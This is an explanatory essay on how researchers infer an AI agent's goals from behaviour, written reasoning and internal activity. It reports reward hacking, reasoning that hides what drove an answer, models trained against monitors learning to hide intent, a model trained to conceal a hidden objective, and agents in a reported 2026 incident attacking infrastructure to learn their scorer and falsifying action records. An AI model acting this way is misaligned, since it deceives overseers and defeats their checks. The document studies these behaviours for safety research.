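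The mouse also had a goal other than the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the top right five-by-five squares. In some test mazes it ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. Anyone who tested it in only one of these mazes would have seen only one of its two goals.

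In another version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. So colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since seeking yellow things and seeking diagonal lines would have earned the same reward in training.

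In a third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. The agent had come to pursue a means to reward even when it no longer led to reward.

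*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that bears on whether an agent aims at reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost some for each incorrect one, and could observe the rewards it had received. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

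The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, kept losing reward, and ended up with far less than an agent that moved at random. An agent that used what it knew about its rewards to get more of them would have stopped following and tried another order. This is good evidence that the agent was not a reward-seeker, although every step of its training had rewarded it for visiting the right spheres. The evidence is not conclusive, because following had rarely led to losses before, and the agent may never have learned how to respond to them.

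Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation excludes this kind of explanation by requiring that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if a small amount of extra training, or a better prompt, would quickly bring out the behaviour. The sphere agent got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view upside down, but this failure was not evidence of any goal.

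The same check would be useful in the cooperation game. If the display had shown a payment of 3 in every training round, a real network would never have seen a zero in that position. It might defect in the withdrawal test because it had been cooperating to get the payment, or because the unfamiliar number disrupts its processing.

Goals can also generalise partially. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost some if a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but had no other value. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. But it collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly as intended.

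Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. They call for more systematic experiments.

### Predicting preferences from training history

In a more systematic experiment, Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents to reach an object in a small maze that changed every episode. Each object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step.

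The researchers first trained twelve agents, one for each combination of colour and shape. Then they made eight copies of each and gave every copy a second round of training with a different red or black object as the goal. They left out blue because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways. With the original twelve, this produced 108 agents.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, so there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Since the agents had never had to choose between objects in this way during training, their choices might have been erratic.

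To find out, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, using the method that ranks chess players. The scores assume the Boltzmann model of choice described earlier. With β = 1, if object A scores 1 point more than object B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should pick A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually picked A over B, B over C, and C over A.

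Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases. This average leaves out pairs that were nearly tied, and it covers about 300 agents, because they also trained 190 agents in mazes that contained a distracting object. So most of the agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes followed a consistent order of preference.

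Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although its second round of training rewarded neither.

The effect was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The first agent's preference for red already led it to the red cross, so it had less need to learn about the shape.

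Brown and Young use this explanation to predict these preferences numerically, with a method they call latent policy gradients. The method represents each agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and calculates an object's value from them. It then simulates each stage of training by changing the numbers in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach the current goal, until the goal's value reaches a fixed level.

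In a simplified case, an object's value is the sum of one number for its colour and one for its shape. All the numbers start at zero, and each stage of training continues until the goal is worth 1. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it next adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
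|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The middle row contains all the effects that Brown and Young observed. Diamonds keep their value, red gains value, and crosses gain less than they would have alone. Between a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would prefer the diamond, even though its last goal was a cross. The last row shows that reversing the order reverses this preference.

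The full method replaces the equal division with a table of 55 numbers, which allows some features to gain value faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. The updated numbers are

w′ = w + ((1/τ − v)/‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ

where **w** holds the agent's ten numbers, φ lists the goal's features, *S* is the table, *v* is the goal's current value and 1/τ is the level at which training stops. Brown and Young fitted *S*, τ and a starting value to the agents' choices. These 57 numbers are the same for every agent, so predicting a particular agent requires only its training history.

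Brown and Young measured the error of the predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The method's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.204 for a version that considered only the last stage of training. Even fitting separate feature values to each agent's actual choices gave an error of 0.125, so the method could not have done much better without a more complex account of value. When they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted agents with two stages better than the alternatives did.

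A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. Order therefore matters in some cases but explains little of the overall variation. All the agents had the same kind of network, the same kind of maze and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. It is unknown whether the method would work for a language model, whose training has many more stages and whose goals don't divide neatly into colours and shapes.

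Changing the environment provides evidence that the training record alone does not. The agent that learned the red diamond and then the red cross and the agent that learned only the red cross both have perfect records on red crosses, but an observer who knows their histories can predict that they will behave differently with diamonds.

### Ambiguous training, stated formally

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of how training leaves an agent's goals undetermined. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training includes. The two functions diverge substantially if, in some possible situation, every policy that is optimal for one is very bad for the other.

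The game fits both definitions. Its training rounds never distinguish the joint payoff from the agent's own payoff plus the payment, but the swap test does. In that test, when its partner cooperates, the payment agent also cooperates and produces a joint payoff of 3, whereas defecting would have produced 8.

On their definition, an agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent is optimal in training but, in new situations, is optimal for some other utility function and does very badly on the original one. They prove that if the training environment is ambiguous in this way, and the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it might produce one whose goal misgeneralises.

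The theorem depends on that second condition, and it shows only what is possible. Real training methods favour some policies over others, as Brown and Young's agents favoured shapes over colours. The theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favoured the intended goal, but the method's designers would have to know that it favoured that goal.

Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in honesty. In one example, an AI system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every training label is right, the system could have learned to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think. The two policies give different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find, and nobody can provide reliable labels for that code. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn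 to predict, because the policy that earns the most reward then reproduces those mistakes.

### What many interventions can recover

A few interventions can separate a few motives, and a theorem that Richens and Everitt published in 2024 seems to imply that enough interventions would reveal everything about an agent. As Friedl and colleagues report the theorem, an agent that performs optimally under every change to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. Ward and colleagues add that an observer can work out this causal structure from the agent's behaviour.

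But the observer recovers the agent's picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues point out that the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, so it doesn't show what the agent wants.

A much simpler case shows why it helps to know the goal. Suppose the payment agent cannot see its partner's choice and believes that its partner will cooperate with probability *q*. For a payment *p*, cooperation beats defection by *p* − 2 if the partner cooperates and by *p* − 1 if it defects, so the average advantage is

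q(p − 2) + (1 − q)(p − 1) = p − 1 − q

The agent starts to cooperate when the payment passes 1 + *q*. An experimenter can raise the payment slowly from 1 to 2 and note where the agent switches. If it switches at 1.5, it believes its partner cooperates half the time.

But this works only if the experimenter knows how much the agent cares about the payment. An agent that counted the payment at 80% of its value would switch when 0.8*p* passed 1 + *q*, so a switch at *p* = 1.5 would mean that *q* was 0.2. The same switch can therefore come from an agent that fully values the payment and thinks its partner is fairly cooperative, or from one that values it less and thinks its partner usually defects.

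Conversely, Ward and colleagues' test must assume that the agent and the observer share a model of the environment in order to recover what the agent intends. The C-4 example shows what can go wrong when this assumption may not hold. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem in separating a person's goals from how the person makes decisions. In both cases, an observer can learn one of the two from behaviour by assuming something about the other.

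### What a passed test supports

Suppose an agent cooperates in the withdrawal test and defects in the swap test. This rules out the payment agent and the label agent, but the agent could still care about either the joint payoff or only its partner's payoff. The experimenter can distinguish these motives by raising the agent's own payoff for defecting against a cooperating partner from 5 to 9. The joint-payoff agent would then defect, because defecting gives a total of 9 rather than 6, while an agent that cared only about its partner's payoff would still cooperate, because cooperating gives the partner 3 rather than 0.

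The permeable wall in CoinRun worked in the same way. Langosco and colleagues had two explanations for why an agent ran to the end of the level, and they built a level in which the two predicted different behaviour. More levels with solid walls would not have helped them tell which explanation was right.

So a result supports one motive only over the particular rivals that someone has thought to test. Checking every combination of outcomes soon becomes impractical, since ten features of a situation have 1,023 possible combinations. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can check every set of outcomes their definition covers.

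The result also applies only to the range of conditions in the test. An agent that maximises the joint payoff plus a tenth of any payment would cooperate in the withdrawal test by 6 to 5 and defect in the swap test by 8 to 3.3, so it would look like an agent that maximises only the joint payoff. But if someone then offered it 20 for defecting against a cooperating partner, defection would score 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 and cooperation 6, so it would defect. The original tests never offered more than 3, so they could not show that a larger payment would change its choice.

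Designers can test a wider range of conditions, including large payments, payments for the wrong option and unfamiliar partners. If the agent still cooperates, they can claim that its cooperation survives those changes, provided that it behaves in tests as it would under the same conditions in use. An agent that recognises tests might behave differently in them.

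## What stated reasoning and internal measurements show

An agent that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, so investigators also look for evidence beyond its choices. They can read what it writes before it acts and measure the activity inside its network.

### What an agent writes before it acts

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it can reveal a motive directly. If the payment agent in the game wrote "cooperating costs me 2, but the payment of 3 makes up for it", a reader would correctly conclude that it cooperates for the payment.

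The same agent might instead write that cooperation is good for both players. The policy-gradient rule reinforces everything the agent produced before a well-rewarded act, including its writing. If a sentence about helping the partner often comes before cooperation, training makes that sentence more likely, even if it has no influence on the choice. The problem gets worse if the grader also scores the reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving without writing down its intention.

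To check whether a model reports what influenced its answer, an experimenter first has to know what the influence was. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch. In such cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

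"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" describes a model trained in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the prompts. In five of the settings, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, even though the reward had made its answers depend on the hint.

Newer models show a similar gap between reasoning and action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two training checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 line reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

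Leaving a hint out of the stated reasoning isn't necessarily lying, since the hint may have influenced the answer through processing that never reached the text. This raises the question of whether the text influences the action at all. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a text grid where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves immediately.

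The forced choice typically settled on the model's eventual move about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model's choice also appeared in writing at an identifiable point. The forced choice had settled before that point in about 752 of them, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reader relying only on the written statement would therefore have placed the decision much too late.

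The text still affected the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the probability of the eventual move was still below 70%, the forced choice switched to the second choice every time. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. When they gave the model the description of one situation followed by reasoning it had written for another, it mostly favoured the move that went with the reasoning.

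Written reasoning can therefore help cause an action without fully explaining it. These experiments also concern the choice of a move, and a model pursuing the goal could write the same words about the same wall as a model pursuing a grader's approval.

### A motive attributed from transcripts

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had far more written reasoning to study than any experiment provides. The fullest account of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

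METR concluded that the agents seemed to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. As part of the evidence, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label the reasons each one expressed, allowing several per agent.

| Reason expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
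| To find a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program that the agent's task was about | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

These counts show which reasons the agents mentioned, but not which ones an agent needed to join the attack. An agent with the first two reasons might have joined for either one alone. A second classification assigned each agent one primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR considers the boundary between these motives unclear, since an agent could have wanted other agents' transcripts for what they revealed about the scorer.

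The agents' behaviour gives the conclusion some independent support. They had already found a way to work out the expected answer to any of their tasks, but they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer because they believed it would also check how they had obtained the answer. By the reasoning of Ward and colleagues' test, they cannot have wanted only the answer, because they carried on after they had it. They might still have wanted a legitimate solution to copy, although many were confident that their task had none.

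One of the main coordinating agents came close to a withdrawal test by accident. It was acting on the possibility that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the agents' tasks. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, it appeared to stop pursuing the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR notes that the agent may have run out of budget.

Helpfulness towards other agents is harder to interpret. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and would produce information only for the others, and some of them called this altruistic. But many of these agents also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that believes this expects to lose very little, so its sacrifice is weak evidence of how much it cares about the others.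 Some agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

The investigators had serious doubts about their own method. There were too many long transcripts for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They also had no time to check the labels in the table carefully. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis did not state explicitly that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the act. METR found no specific case in which Sol lied but could not rule it out.

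Agents also falsified some records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned to ignore the possibility of a scorer reading it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If that guess is right, the reasoning is more trustworthy than it would be after training against a monitor.

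The evidence suggests that an interest in the scorer was a motive for most of the agents, but it is much less clear why they wanted to pass the test. An agent could have written that it needed to understand the scorer whether it wanted reward, wanted to finish whatever task it had, or wanted some later benefit from passing.

### Information that a network has but may not use

While a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called its activity. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a piece of information from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains that information in a form the probe can use.

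Suppose a network for the cooperation game computes three numbers from the display. Each is the difference that cooperating makes to something: *o* for the agent's own payoff, *u* for its partner's payoff and *p* for the payment. The network cooperates if

o + αu + βp > 0

With a cooperating partner, *o* is −2, *u* is 3 and *p* is 3. The joint-payoff agent has α = 1 and β = 0, and the payment agent has α = 0 and β = 1. Both get a total of 1 and cooperate.

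A probe could read the partner's gain, *u*, from either network, because both compute it. But the payment agent multiplies *u* by zero, so a researcher who found it there would be wrong to conclude that the agent cared about its partner.

Editing the activity distinguishes the two agents. If the researcher sets *u* to 0, the joint-payoff agent's total falls to −2 and it defects, while the payment agent still gets 1 and cooperates. Setting *p* to 0 has the opposite result. The display stays the same throughout, so the agent sees nothing unusual that might reveal a test, which is an advantage over the withdrawal and swap tests.

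### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, carried out both steps on a real agent. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no separate model of the game's rules to search through, and Bush and colleagues asked whether it had still learned to plan.

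They looked for two pieces of information about each square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could also take the value "never". The network keeps 32 numbers for every square in each of its three layers, and the probe uses them to calculate a score for each of the five values:

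score for value *k* = w_k · g

Here **g** is the list of 32 numbers, and **w**_k is a list of 32 weights the probe learned. The probe predicts the value with the highest score.

A probe could do well by computing the agent's route itself, so Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board alone. Probes trained on the agent's activity did far better. Together, the predictions for individual squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the predictions became more accurate with further computation, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

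These results could still have come from information the network didn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent took the short route. They added the "never" weights to the activity for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for value *k* by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. If the network reads its own activity roughly as the probe does, it should now plan to take the long route.

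An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The comparison was edits of similar size made with the weights of untrained, random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
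| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the path experiments, random probes sent the agent the long way in about three attempts out of ten, so disturbing the network can sometimes be enough to redirect the agent. Their results also varied a lot from one probe to another, while the trained probes were much more reliable. The effect on boxes was weaker, especially in the first layer. Each experiment used 200 levels, but these were rotated and reflected versions of 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

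The experiment provides good evidence that the agent forms a plan and that the plan guides its moves, but it does not show what the plan is for. An agent that aimed to get boxes onto targets and one that aimed to finish the level would plan the same pushes, since finishing requires every box to be on a target. The agent still solved the level after a successful edit to the plan, so the edit changed its route without changing where the boxes ended up. To investigate the agent's motive, a researcher would need to read and edit its plan in a situation where different aims require different plans.

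### A test between an end and a means

An edit that changes an agent's choice may also fail to show whether the agent wants something for its own sake. The earlier agent that receives a payment equal to its partner's payoff cares only about its own payoff and that payment. But its network might calculate the partner's gain *u*, use it to estimate the payment, and add only that estimate to *o*. Setting *u* to 0 would then make this agent defect, just as it would the joint-payoff agent.

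A second edit distinguishes them. The researcher sets *u* to 0 but holds the network's estimate of the payment at 3.

| | No edit | *u* set to 0 | *u* set to 0, payment estimate held at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint-payoff agent** | 1, cooperates | −2, defects | −2, defects |
| **Agent paid its partner's payoff** | 1, cooperates | −2, defects | 1, cooperates |

The first edit shows that both networks use information about the partner's gain. The second shows that the paid agent uses it only to estimate its payment. To design the second edit, the researcher would have to think of the rival motive first and know where the network stores its estimate of the payment. Neither is easy in a language model with billions of parameters.

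### What probes add for language-model agents

Probes can still help with a problem the behavioural tests faced, which is that an agent may take a wrong turn either because it has the wrong goal or because it is mistaken about where it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared gpt-oss-20b's moves in grids of various sizes with the best possible moves. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference to how well the agent did, so it was not simply relying on one familiar layout.

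The agent had a bias towards keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key, although mistakes were rare in these grids. In another grid, two paths to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected more keys than it could use, but it had learned to do so from a reward for opening chests. Here the prompt explained what keys were, which may have made the key seem worth having.

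Arghal and colleagues could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. They could also recover several planned moves. They found the agent's actions broadly consistent with this information, so some moves that look like mistakes on the real grid may make sense on the model's inaccurate map. After the model reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

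Finding a key's location in an agent's internal map helps to separate a mistaken belief from a different aim, but it does not show that the agent wants the key. An agent that wanted to avoid the key would also need to know where it was.

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how well the same model's actions followed from what it seemed to know and prefer. They used probes to estimate the probability that the model placed itself in each possible state. From its choices, they inferred how much it valued each state. Their belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by its actual move, compared with the best single move given those beliefs:

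R = max over a′ of E[value after a′] − E[value after a]

Suppose the probes assign probability 0.8 to the agent being on square X and 0.2 to it being on square Y. Moving up is worth 2 from X and 0 from Y, while moving left is worth 1 from either. Up has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and left has an expected value of 1. If the agent moves left, the gap in expected value is 0.6.

Reasoning made the model's moves fit its apparent beliefs and preferences better. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act without reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. However, the probes became worse at reading the model's position. On states left out of their training data, they identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it.

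The preferences deserve less confidence than the beliefs. Even after reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A large gap between predicted and actual moves could mean that the model acted against its preferences or that the researchers inferred them badly. Three examples that do not depend on the inferred values show the model failing to act on correct information. In each, it moved into a wall after correctly reporting, in a separate query, that the way was blocked.

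Edits to the model's activity had little effect. One edit, meant to produce a particular move, succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activity in a layer for up to 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. A probe could read from the same place how settled the model's choice was, but that is different information from which move it had chosen, so the failure of the edits is less surprising. Okcu and colleagues say that their edits failed to control the move, but that this does not prove the network left the information unused.

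### A hidden objective that auditors had to find

These experiments began with a suspected plan or belief, but auditors of a new model may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim and asked other researchers to discover it. Models deliberately trained to have a known trait are called model organisms, and they are useful because auditors' findings can be checked against that trait.

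The secret aim was to do whatever reward models score highly, including what they score highly by mistake. Reward models are networks that score other models' answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 strange biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited some that this later training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the aim.

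Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. Those three could examine the network and its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams combined searches of the training data, behavioural tests and sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks a network's activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

The audit shows that investigators can find an aim without a short list of candidates. It doesn't show that they could have found it from internal measurements alone, because they also had the training data. The invented documents in that data described the preferences openly, and a search could find them. If ordinary reinforcement learning produced a similar aim, there might be no document describing it.

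### How internal evidence can mislead

A name for a pattern of activity is an interpretation, and it can be as ambiguous as the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose researchers train a probe on the game's training rounds to recognise the option that helps the partner. In those rounds that option always has the green label, so a probe that detects only the colour would make no mistakes. The researchers could then call the pattern "helping the partner", edit it, and see the label agent change its choice, even though the pattern represented only the colour. Testing on rounds in which the green option harms the partner would expose the mistake.

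*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) takes up four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a language model really represents something. Readings should be accurate, fit together and work across different subjects, and the network should use the information in the expected way. Probes trained only for accuracy may pick up a property that merely coincides with the right one in a tidy set of examples, as the green label does.

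Steering can test whether a model uses an internal pattern, but a positive result may not mean much. Zare discusses a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Editing them changed how often the model exploited faulty scoring, blackmailed someone or flattered the user, so the patterns influence its behaviour. But a model can also represent the fear of a character in a story, and text about frightened people may connect fear with certain actions. Zare therefore accepts the results as evidence of an effect, without concluding that the model itself has the emotion. The same caution applies to a pattern called "grader", which might be active because the model is trying to please a grader or because it is reading about one.

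Edits can also push a network into states that no input would produce. In the game, *u* never exceeds 4 during training. If researchers set it to 50, they might learn little from the resulting choice about how the agent normally decides. Random edits of the same size, like those in the Sokoban experiment, help to show whether a disturbance alone would have the same effect. Copying activity from another real input is less disruptive, but it can still combine values that never occur together.

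A motive may also depend on many parts of the network at once. Suppose a network stores the partner's gain in two places and uses whichever number is larger. Deleting either copy leaves the total at 1, so the network still cooperates, but deleting both lowers the total to −2, and it defects. A researcher who tested the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the partner's gain did not matter. Mixed motives caused the same problem in the behavioural tests. Here, the researcher also may not know how many copies there are.

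A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be elsewhere, the edit may have been too small, or the network may not use the information at all. If an edit reliably has an effect that only one of the proposed motives predicts, and random edits do nothing similar, the result would be hard to explain unless the network uses something close to what the researcher thinks it uses.

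### Disturbing an agent and letting go

A single edit shows what an agent does while someone interferes with it. Zare proposes testing what it does afterwards, to distinguish a stable disposition from behaviour that depends on evaluation conditions. Researchers would disturb the agent's activity for some time, stop, and see whether the agent returns to appropriate behaviour. They would run this test in new situations that match the original ones but do not repeat the prompt or signs of reward that first produced the behaviour.

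The agent's return to its earlier behaviour after a disturbance is weak evidence by itself of why it acts. During a review, the email agent from the toy example has a score *z* of 5, so it withholds private content 99.3% of the time. If a researcher subtracts 6 from the score, it withholds content only 27% of the time. When the researcher stops, the score is 5 again and the agent behaves as before. This happens in both the unconditional and the conditional complier, because neither keeps any trace of the disturbance.

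The test can therefore be informative only if the agent carries something over from one step to the next, such as notes, memories or its own earlier messages. Zare also requires a matched control, a second system that behaves identically in the evaluation but was made to do so in a different way. Researchers might have prompted it to behave well instead of training it, or trained it to respond to signs of evaluation rather than to the underlying reasons. If both systems recover in the same way, the test does not distinguish them.

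Suppose two email agents keep notes between tasks, one trained to protect privacy and the other trained only to respond to signs of review. For 20 tasks, researchers disturb both so that they disclose messages, and their notes fill up with examples. The researchers then stop the disturbance and give the agents new tasks with no sign of review. If only the first agent goes back to withholding private content, the disturbance may not explain the difference, because the second might have disclosed messages without signs of review even if it had never been disturbed. In that case, removing the signs of review separates the agents, and the disturbance shows only whether the first agent's habit survives a run of contrary examples.

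Zare acknowledges that a bad disposition can recover as reliably as a good one, so researchers have to judge separately whether the behaviour the agent returns to is appropriate. A return to good behaviour would not rule out that the agent is the payment agent, which might resume cooperating after every disturbance as long as the display showed a payment of 3.

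## Whether training can aim at the reason

Designers who struggle to identify an agent's motive after training might try to produce the right one during training. They should first ask whether they need it. If every future round of the cooperation game will show a payment of 3 and a green label on cooperation, the joint-payoff agent, the payment agent and the label agent will serve equally well. The designers then need only good evidence that the agent behaves reliably in such rounds, and keeping the payment may be easier than changing the agent's motive.

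An agent's reason for acting matters when designers have to predict behaviour they have not seen, such as what the agent will do with new payoffs or without a payment.

The kind of rule matters too. Baum and colleagues point out that drivers slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it, and that most societies tolerate this. A driver in a hurry occasionally pays a fine, and this does little harm. But nobody thinks a large enough profit makes fraud acceptable.

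### Norms and prices

Baum and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in 1975 that some reasons work by excluding others. On this view, a confidentiality rule gives the email agent a reason not to disclose a message and also requires it to ignore the deal that disclosure would close. Another rule can still override this one. Forwarding a message may be right if the message reveals a threat to someone's safety, but the deal can never justify forwarding it.

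A reward measures the deal and the disclosure on the same scale. Suppose closing a deal adds *g* to the reward, a disclosure subtracts 4, and a reviewer is certain to notice the disclosure.

| Situation | Agent that weighs a cost of 4 | Agent that excludes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure closes a deal worth 1 | 1 − 4 = −3; withholds | withholds |
| Disclosure closes a deal worth 10 | 10 − 4 = 6; discloses | withholds |
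| Disclosure would protect someone, and the reward ignores this | 0 − 4 = −4; withholds | may disclose |

Perfect review would not solve this problem, because the reviewer in the table already notices every violation. A penalty of 40 would only change how large a gain must be to outweigh it, and Baum and colleagues expect that agents in use will sometimes face larger gains than any in training. They acknowledge that scoring the norm separately, and always ranking it above the task, would prevent any gain from outweighing the norm. But such a ranking fixes in advance which takes priority in every context, and the score still counts only the violations that someone notices.

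They argue that this kind of training shapes a policy only through reward, that a reward can express a norm only as a penalty, and that an agent that chooses means to its ends weighs penalties against gains. They conclude that training can instil norms only as penalties to be weighed against gains.

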